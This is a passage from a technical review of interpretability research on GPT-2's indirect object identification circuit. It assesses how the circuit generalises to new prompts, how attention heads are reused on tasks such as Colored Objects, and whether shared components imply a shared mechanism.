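(The TripleIO logit differences imply a faithfulness of 0.794, so the reported 0.778 may be a slip.)

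All 26 heads appear in both new circuits, and the paper concludes that the original circuit generalises "surprisingly well". The overlap figures are weak evidence for this, because adding 10 edges to a circuit of 110 always gives an overlap of 110/120, or 92%, whatever the model does.

The path patching results are better evidence. Repeating the 2022 search on the new prompts turned up no additional name movers. The four original S-inhibition heads again had the largest effects on the name movers' queries. The heads that fed the S-inhibition heads from the second "John" also fed them from the second "Mary", but their effect on the answer was reversed at the second "Mary". So the model seems to reuse the main heads in the same roles.

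The faithfulness scores are less favourable. The base circuit misses about 10% of the model's logit difference, while the new circuits miss 24% and about 21%. The extra edges clearly improve the match on TripleIO, but on DoubleIO they turn an excess of 0.604 into a shortfall of 0.497, which is hardly closer to the model's logit difference. If the base circuit lacked only these ten edges, adding them should give a match at least as good as on the original prompts.

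The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. GPT-2 small appears to use the same heads when both names are repeated, but the published circuit does not predict the model's behaviour on these prompts, and the published algorithm does not determine which answer the model should give.

It is also unclear how the model chooses between the repeated names. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when Mary comes before John in the opening clause. The authors suspect this is due to previous token head 2.2, which attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and they call this a "first come, first serve" mechanism. But according to the 2022 account, more attention to Mary from this head should strengthen the signal that her name is a repeat, making the correct answer less likely. The first name in templates like these is also the one followed by "and", so the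 head may be responding to that word rather than to the order. The authors leave a detailed study to future work.

### A name inside a place name

An informal forum post from August 2026 describes a milder way to repeat the indirect object. It compares prompts such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with otherwise identical prompts about "Cedar Park". The comparison used 128 matched pairs of prompts, made from eight templates and sixteen pairs of names.

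The extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.84 across pairs. The share of prompts on which the model preferred Mary fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, about one prompt in 128. The drop in logit difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0024), but pairs that share templates and names are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

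The duplicate token heads still responded at the "Mary" in "Mary Park", where their average attention to the earlier "Mary" was 0.53 to 0.57, compared with almost zero at "Cedar". The S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", although two of them shifted noticeably towards the park's name. Detecting a repeated name is therefore apparently not enough to suppress it. Something has to determine which repeated name the S-inhibition heads attend to, and the 2022 paper did not explain this.

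In the 2022 experiment, an additional "Mary" lowered the logit difference by 2.32, ten times as much. One likely reason is that "Mary had a good day" makes Mary the subject of a sentence, whereas "Mary Park" isn't a person. If the S-inhibition heads attend to the person who is acting, the first case should disrupt them much more. This explanation would fit the attention patterns in both experiments, but neither tests it.

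The prompts in each 2026 pair also differ by only one word, whereas the 2022 prompts gained a whole sentence. The 2022 control sentence mentioned John again, which could have helped the model. No control added a neutral sentence such as "The weather was good", so some of the 2022 drop may be unrelated to repeating "Mary". A fairer test would compare the name with a neutral word in the same slot, once as a subject and once inside a place name.

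The post includes no ablations or patching, so it shows where heads attend but not how that attention affects the answer. It also does not explain why the negative name movers shifted towards the park's name much more than the ordinary name movers did. Copy suppression may be the reason, since "Mary Park" repeats the name the model is about to predict.

### Circuits found on one kind of prompt and tested on another

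All these experiments start from the 2022 circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) instead searched for a new circuit on each kind of prompt and tested how well it worked on the others. They did this for four tasks, including IOI. Their IOI prompts included ordinary ones in either name order, passive sentences, sentences with three people, and sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y". A "filler" version repeated the indirect object, much like DoubleIO, in a sentence such as "Mary was talking on the phone."

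For each version, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges, then compared its score on another version with the score of the circuit found for that version. They counted a shortfall as a failure only if it was larger than the variation expected from resampling the test prompts. Of the seven pairs they tested on GPT-2 small, six transferred in only one direction and one failed in both.

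The following scores are partial evidence. A score of 1 would match the full model, and 0 would match a run on an altered prompt.

| Circuit found on | Tested on ordinary prompts | Tested on filler prompts | Tested on letter prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, both orders | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary prompts, BABA only | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Filler prompts | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
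| Letter prompts | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The pair that failed in both directions was ordinary names, such as "Mary", and letters, as in "Person X". The two circuits shared 30% of the edges that occurred in either, compared with 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same dataset. Circuits from a slower search, which ablates each edge directly, also worked poorly on each other's prompts. This is fairly strong evidence that GPT-2 small handles the two kinds of name somewhat differently, even though the algorithm would be the same for both.

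The evidence is weaker for prompts that repeat the indirect object. The ordinary circuit scored 0.61 on these filler prompts, slightly better than the 0.56 scored by the circuit found on them. Only the reverse transfer, from filler to ordinary prompts, failed. With direct edge ablation, both circuits scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on both kinds of prompt, so the failure may come from the search method rather than the model. The BABA circuit also beat the filler prompts' own circuit by 0.33 on filler prompts, so a circuit's score on the prompts it came from is a poor guide to the best possible score.

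GPT-2 small's accuracy also fell from about 99% on ordinary prompts to 68.4% on filler prompts and 60.8% on prompts with three people. Rai and colleagues warn that a lower score on such prompts may reflect their difficulty rather than a different mechanism.

The ordinary circuit did not outperform the model on filler prompts, although it did in the S2 Hacking experiment. The choice of altered prompts may explain the difference. Rai and colleagues replaced only the second "John" with a new name, so the altered filler prompts still repeat "Mary". Components outside the circuit can therefore still signal that "Mary" is repeated, whereas the earlier knockout removed this signal.

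The same paper shows why a good average score can hide such differences. A circuit found on IOI scored only 0.24 on a task of continuing a repeated sequence, and the circuit found on that task scored −0.47 on IOI. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two kinds of prompt scored 0.63 on both, and a reader could not tell from that score that the circuit combines two mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping prompts before searching for circuits. Their method, DCD-Cluster, estimates how much each edge matters on each prompt and groups prompts with similar patterns. On GPT-2 small, it separated the two tasks perfectly and separated most of the IOI prompts that use letters from those that use names. However, when circuits transferred in at least one direction, its groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Rai and colleagues present the groups as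 hypotheses about the model's mechanisms, which seems right given these results.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt. Its method, ACC++, takes a head that attends to a particular word and removes contributions from earlier components until that attention falls below a threshold. It then repeats this for the heads that made those contributions. On IOI prompts, GPT-2 small's circuits formed clear clusters that depended strongly on the order of the names, and heads received different signals in different clusters. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, smaller changes in wording mattered more.

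This raises the possibility that two prompts may use the same heads and connections while the information sent along those connections differs, which the 2024 comparison of heads and edges could easily miss. However, Franco and colleagues trace the causes of attention, so their circuits don't measure how much of the final logit difference each signal explains.

### Prompts that the model gets wrong

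A model can have low accuracy on IOI without confusing the two names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report that GPT-2 small solved only 79.7% of 300 fairly ordinary IOI prompts. They describe this as within the range reported in the 2022 paper, but that paper's figure was 99.3%.

The two numbers measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted a prompt as correct if "Mary" had a higher logit than "John". Moghadasi and Ghaderi had the model generate the next few tokens, always choosing the most probable one, and required the first word to be "Mary". If the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 30% and "John" 1%, the prompt counts as correct under the 2022 measure but not under the newer one. Since "Mary" has an average probability of only 49% on the original prompts, another word can easily be more probable.

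Most of the failures involved one object, "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that used it (93.3%), compared with 19 of the 255 prompts (7.5%) that used the other seven objects, such as a drink or a book. The authors initially suspected that the word "keys" interfered with the choice of name. A simpler possibility is that "the" often follows "the keys to", as in "the keys to the car", and their scoring would count that continuation as a failure. If so, these prompts reveal little about how the model chooses between Mary and John. They do show that the object can affect whether the model outputs a name at all, which the 2022 circuit was never meant to explain.

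Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for a cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. One of 24,576 features in the residual stream entering layer 8 stood out because it was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. Its published label concerned cryptographic keys.

But removing this feature did not help. The model answered two of the 45 "keys" prompts correctly, down from three. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new sets of prompts with other random seeds, the model still failed on at least 75% of those about keys, but a different feature usually ranked first. They conclude that the effect of the word is real but that the feature is only a correlate. The model's overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7% across the five seeds, and the headline figure comes from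 the least favourable set.

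## Heads that also serve other tasks

All the experiments so far use sentences in which GPT-2 small has to choose between names. But the circuit's 26 heads run on every text the model reads, and most text doesn't involve that choice. Showing that these heads perform IOI therefore doesn't show that IOI is their purpose. If head 9.9 also copies words that aren't names, the circuit is no less accurate as an account of IOI, since the head still copies "Mary". But the description of the head is then incomplete, because the label "name mover" covers only what it does on the task where researchers found it.

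Some earlier results already suggested that the circuit's heads have uses beyond the original IOI prompts. Several of the heads detect repetition in random tokens, head 10.7 suppresses repeated words of all kinds, and the main heads seem to keep their roles when IOI prompts repeat both names. A stricter test is whether the circuit also handles a task without names.

### Colored Objects

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, chose a task called Colored Objects. Each prompt begins with a solved example, then lists three new objects (such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter) and ends with a question about the colour of one of them. For the pencil, the correct answer is "Blue". As in IOI, the model has to pick one of several earlier words in the prompt and copy it.

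GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so the team used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. This model gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. It always named one of the three colours in the question, and guessing randomly among them would have scored 33%.

Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, so they first had to find the IOI circuit again. The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject on every IOI prompt, and path patching found the same kinds of heads as in GPT-2 small. The main difference was the negative name mover, head 19.1, which had the largest direct effect on the logit difference of any head. It attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit, which favors the correct answer, "Mary". The negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of "Mary" instead.

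The team then traced Colored Objects in the same way, and found three steps:

1. At the second "pencil", duplicate token and induction heads attend to the first "pencil" or to the token after it.
2. At the end of the prompt, "content gatherer" heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 attend mainly to the second "pencil" and the word "color", and bring information about the question to the last token.
3. Mover heads attend to the colour words and copy the one they attend to most.

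The first and last steps of the Colored Objects task use largely the same heads as IOI. Heads 15.14 and 16.15, for example, are important movers in both tasks. In the middle, content gatherers take the place of the S-inhibition heads. They use the repeated word to show the model where to look for the answer, whereas in IOI a repeat marks the name to avoid. So GPT-2 medium uses many of the same heads for both tasks, but it does not solve Colored Objects by the 2022 procedure of discarding whatever occurs twice.

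To check the second step, the team stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

### What the overlap figure measures

Merullo and colleagues report that the two circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. The 32 are all the heads that belong to at least one of the circuits:

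- 25 belong to both.
- Four belong only to the IOI circuit (three inhibition heads and the negative mover).
- Three belong only to the Colored Objects circuit (the content gatherers).

The IOI circuit has 29 heads and the other circuit has 28. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads on average. The overlap is too large to be due to chance, but the exact percentage depends on which heads are counted as part of each circuit.

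The team kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, which they judged the lowest threshold that included the components they had described for both tasks. A looser threshold would add heads with weak effects, which may not overlap between the tasks to the same degree. How the team applied the rule is also unclear. Two percent of 384 heads is about eight, so three stages should give at most 24 heads per task, but the overlap figure implies 28 and 29.

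The percentage also gives every head equal weight. Head 18.5 counts as fully shared, although it is much more important for IOI than for Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria for including a component are not well defined, and they do not try to settle how to measure the similarity of two circuits.

As a counterexample, they cite the greater-than task, in which a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They traced this task in GPT-2 medium too, along with one in which the model names a country's capital. For these tasks they divided by the size of the new circuit, including its MLPs. But their search on IOI and Colored Objects covered only heads, so no MLP could count as shared. Using only the heads they list gives a fairer comparison:

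| Circuit | Compared with | Reported overlap | Share of its heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Objects | IOI | 25 of 32 (78%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |
| Greater-than | IOI | 3 of 18 (17%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Greater-than | Colored Objects | 4 of 18 (22%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Capitals | IOI and Colored Objects | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

The contrast remains, though it is smaller than it appears from the reported figures. The greater-than circuit shares three induction heads with the IOI circuit, and the capitals circuit shares four mover heads with it. Much of the rest of the greater-than and capitals circuits consists of MLPs, which compare the years in the first task and build up information about the country in the second.

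*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes a greater-than circuit with seven heads in GPT-2 small. Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the IOI circuit, though Merullo and colleagues see "essentially no overlap" between the two circuits in this model. The two heads presumably perform the same operation in both. In the greater-than example, the token "17" occurs twice, so an induction head at the second "17" attends to the token that followed the first, "32", which is the number needed for the comparison.

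The greater-than circuit also contains induction head 5.1, which is not in the IOI circuit. Kissane and colleagues found that this head mostly responds when at least two consecutive tokens match earlier text, while head 5.5 responds to a single matching token. Greater-than prompts repeat the whole phrase "the year 17", but in a typical IOI sentence only "John" matches. That would explain why 5.1 appears in only one of the circuits.

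We can't infer from this how common reuse is, because Merullo and colleagues picked Colored Objects for needing a strategy similar to that of IOI. The overlap also shrank in larger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. (Ten heads are a smaller fraction of a larger model, so this is a stricter cut-off.) But at least four of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as movers on Colored Objects, outside that task's top ten. The model may therefore use the same kinds of heads for both tasks, but not the same individual heads.

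### The repair experiment

The inhibition heads are active on Colored Objects but don't help with the task. They spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one, and patching them slightly improved the logit difference. The negative mover attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which researchers often take as a sign that a head is idle.

Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads could steer the movers away from the wrong colours, the model should make fewer mistakes. They forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention at the last token equally between the two wrong colours.

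| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. The result for the negative mover alone is the least surprising. That head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours makes them less likely without any contribution from the rest of the circuit.

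In IOI, the inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the movers attend, and they did so here too. The movers' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The negative mover cannot have caused the change in attention, at least for movers in layers 15 to 18, because it comes later, in layer 19. The heads that originally had the largest direct effects on the answer also tended to gain the most (a rank correlation of 0.69).

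This is good evidence that the connection from inhibition heads to movers isn't specific to names, because the team had predicted the effect from IOI and it appeared in a prompt with different words and a different structure. But they measured the movers' attention and contributions only on the 496 prompts that the model already got right, so those measurements don't directly show how the intervention corrected the other answers.

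The improvement in accuracy shows what the movers can do with the right signal, but not that GPT-2 medium can produce that signal. To force attention onto the wrong colours, the researchers had to know which colours were wrong, and ruling out two of three options reveals the third. In normal operation the model doesn't reliably produce this signal, and the inhibition heads do slight harm. These heads may also never split their attention evenly between two words on their own. A control that forced other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours would make the experiment more convincing, but the team used random heads only to test the content gatherers.

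Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about the question arrives too late. The content gatherers are mainly in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so one group has little opportunity to pass information to the other. This is speculation, but it would explain why the model doesn't use a useful mechanism that it has.

### What the IOI heads do on ordinary text

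The evidence from GPT-2 medium concerns different heads from those in the 2022 circuit. For the original heads, the broadest survey comes from Kissane and colleagues, who trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of every layer of GPT-2 small. Each autoencoder breaks the combined output of a layer's twelve heads down into features. Because every feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ with a separate slice for each head, they could calculate how much of it belongs to head $k$:

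$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the highest share for each head and read the passages on which those features were most active. All ten features were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads. They therefore estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs.

Their notes cover several heads in the IOI circuit:

| Head | Class in 2022 | Main features on ordinary text |
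|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | Six variants of "of" |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | Duplicate tokens, in eight of ten features |
| 4.11 | Previous token | Previous tokens, in all ten |
| 5.5, 6.9 | Induction | Induction |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | Phrases of reasoning and justification, such as "just because" |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Copying, usually of names, with some induction |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | Specific concepts, such as where focus should be |
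| 10.1 | Backup name mover | Physical or spatial properties, such as "up" or "hard" |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Official titles |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | Completions after capital letters |

Labels that name a simple operation, such as "induction" or "previous token", are mostly accurate. "Name mover" also fits head 9.9 fairly well. Labels that describe a role in the IOI circuit are much less accurate, especially "backup name mover". That label refers to what a head does on IOI prompts after researchers have removed three other heads, so it was unlikely to describe what the head normally does.

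Another backup head, 10.2, had features for copying digits and for completing web addresses. Kissane and colleagues tested this without the autoencoder by ablating each head in layer 10 on both kinds of prompts. Ablating 10.2 hurt performance the most on both. Ablating this head to change how GPT-2 small handles names would therefore also make the model worse at two unrelated tasks.

The table is only a rough guide to the other heads. Ten features can easily miss a role. The entry for 0.1, for example, omits attention to duplicates, which that head clearly showed in the 2022 test on random tokens. The method also relies on human judgement and misses jobs that several heads do together. Kissane and colleagues consider it better at showing that a head has several roles than that it has just one.

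The signal passed between the heads also seems to be more general than IOI. Three features in layer 5 led Kissane and colleagues to hypothesize that the position signal depends on the word "and". A similar feature in layer 3 responds to repeated words, including ones that aren't names, that earlier appeared next to "and" or "or".

To test this cue, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. Changing both names and adding text in two places preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zero ablation, while changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. GPT-2 small therefore appears to solve IOI partly with a feature that tracks repeated words in pairs and lists.

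The same analysis casts doubt on the name "S-inhibition". Kissane and colleagues followed one path, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the queries of name mover 9.9. The signal on this path changes how much attention goes to the name after "and". It reduces attention to "John" in "Mary and John ... John" but increases attention to "Mary" in "John and Mary ... John". So on half of the prompts, this path seems to promote the right name rather than inhibit the wrong one. The features in this account explain 62% of the variation in the path's attention scores.

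*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) gives the best evidence that GPT-2 small uses the S-inhibition heads' signal elsewhere. Merullo et al. split the weights that determine a head's output into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction. In each S-inhibition head, one or two components connected much more strongly than the others to the queries of head 9.9. They then replaced the output of head 8.10 with various points along one of these directions. At one end, head 9.9 avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other it avoided the second, regardless of which name was correct. Since this bypassed everything that 8.10 normally reads from the prompt, the direction must represent a position rather than a particular name.

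*Talking Heads* connects the mechanism to the task of recalling an item from a list. GPT-2 small gets worse at this as the list grows, and its accuracy depends heavily on the item's position. The paper attributes this to the small space available for marking positions, which becomes crowded as items are added. Interventions on the mechanism often improved accuracy by more than 20%. On this account, the S-inhibition heads carry a general pointer to items in a list, and IOI is the case where the list has two names.

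### Whether shared parts imply a shared mechanism

Merullo and colleagues hope that researchers can explain much of a language model's behaviour with a fairly small number of general building blocks. If so, a circuit for a narrow task is worth finding because its parts will also appear in circuits for other tasks. The successful prediction about the mover heads is some evidence for this view.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object that a part may be shared simply because every task needs it. They found circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task A after removing the circuit for task B, they measure how specific A's circuit is by

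$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A}\Delta_A^B$$

For circuits made of heads and whole MLPs, the average was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another, so removing a task's own circuit was hardly worse than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, at 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they shared few neurons across examples of the same task.

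This is a serious problem for treating overlap as proof of a shared algorithm. With the first search method, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, by the same measure that gave 0.78 for IOI and Colored Objects. It is a smaller problem for the 2023 result, because in the one model that Li and Subramani examined closely, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLPs, which the comparison of IOI and Colored Objects left out. The greater-than and capitals tasks also show that the overlap in heads varies between tasks. IOI is an exception even to the neuron-level result, since removing its neuron circuit didn't change its accuracy, as would be expected if the task depends mostly on attention heads.

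Li and Subramani suggest that models may generalise to new tasks because they can apply the same retrieval operations in new settings, so they don't regard reuse as necessarily a flaw.

The measured overlap also depends on how many components researchers include. *K-MSHC* (2025) compared tasks such as grammar and arithmetic in a nine-billion-parameter model and found that the strongest heads were mostly specific to one task, while the weaker ones overlapped more. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found roughly the opposite for arithmetic written as symbols, code or word problems: the top-ranked neurons were shared across formats, and the lower-ranked ones depended on the format. The two results are compatible because the second paper compares versions of one task. Including weaker components could therefore make different tasks look more alike and versions of the same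 task look less alike.

Even if the heads overlapped perfectly, they might not do the same thing in both tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a head used in several tasks often produces different outputs in each. When two styles of prompt specified the same task, 73% of the relevant heads were shared and their outputs matched. Conversely, *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) found common heads behind seemingly different results. It studied heads that make models reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different types of relation returned different sets of these heads, but the sets had a common core that worked across types.

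One way around these difficulties is to test whether overlap predicts behaviour. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared the MLP neurons that 13 models use for sums written in digits and in words. Models with more overlap were more accurate on sums in English words (r = 0.75) and Spanish words (r = 0.58), but the correlation for Italian was not significant. With only 13 models, general ability could explain both the overlap and the accuracy. But most of the models were also more likely to solve a problem correctly when it engaged the digit circuit more strongly, and general ability can't explain differences within a single model.

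De Varda and colleagues found that a model nearly always answered wrong when it did not engage its digit circuit, but engaging the circuit did not guarantee a right answer. They make no claim about which algorithm the shared neurons carry out. Using shared heads does not guarantee right answers on Colored Objects either, since GPT-2 medium uses most of the IOI heads on that task and still gets half the answers wrong.

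Heads chosen on one task can also have a causal effect on another. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, chose eight heads in Pythia-410M by varying how often two symbols occurred in a meaningless sequence and measuring the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then gave the model sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. But both tasks need a yes-or-no answer, so the heads may help produce the answer rather than compare the evidence. Reuse was also unreliable within the symbol task. When the researchers chose heads on one ordering of the symbols and patched them on another, the results ranged from a close match to worse than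 no patch.
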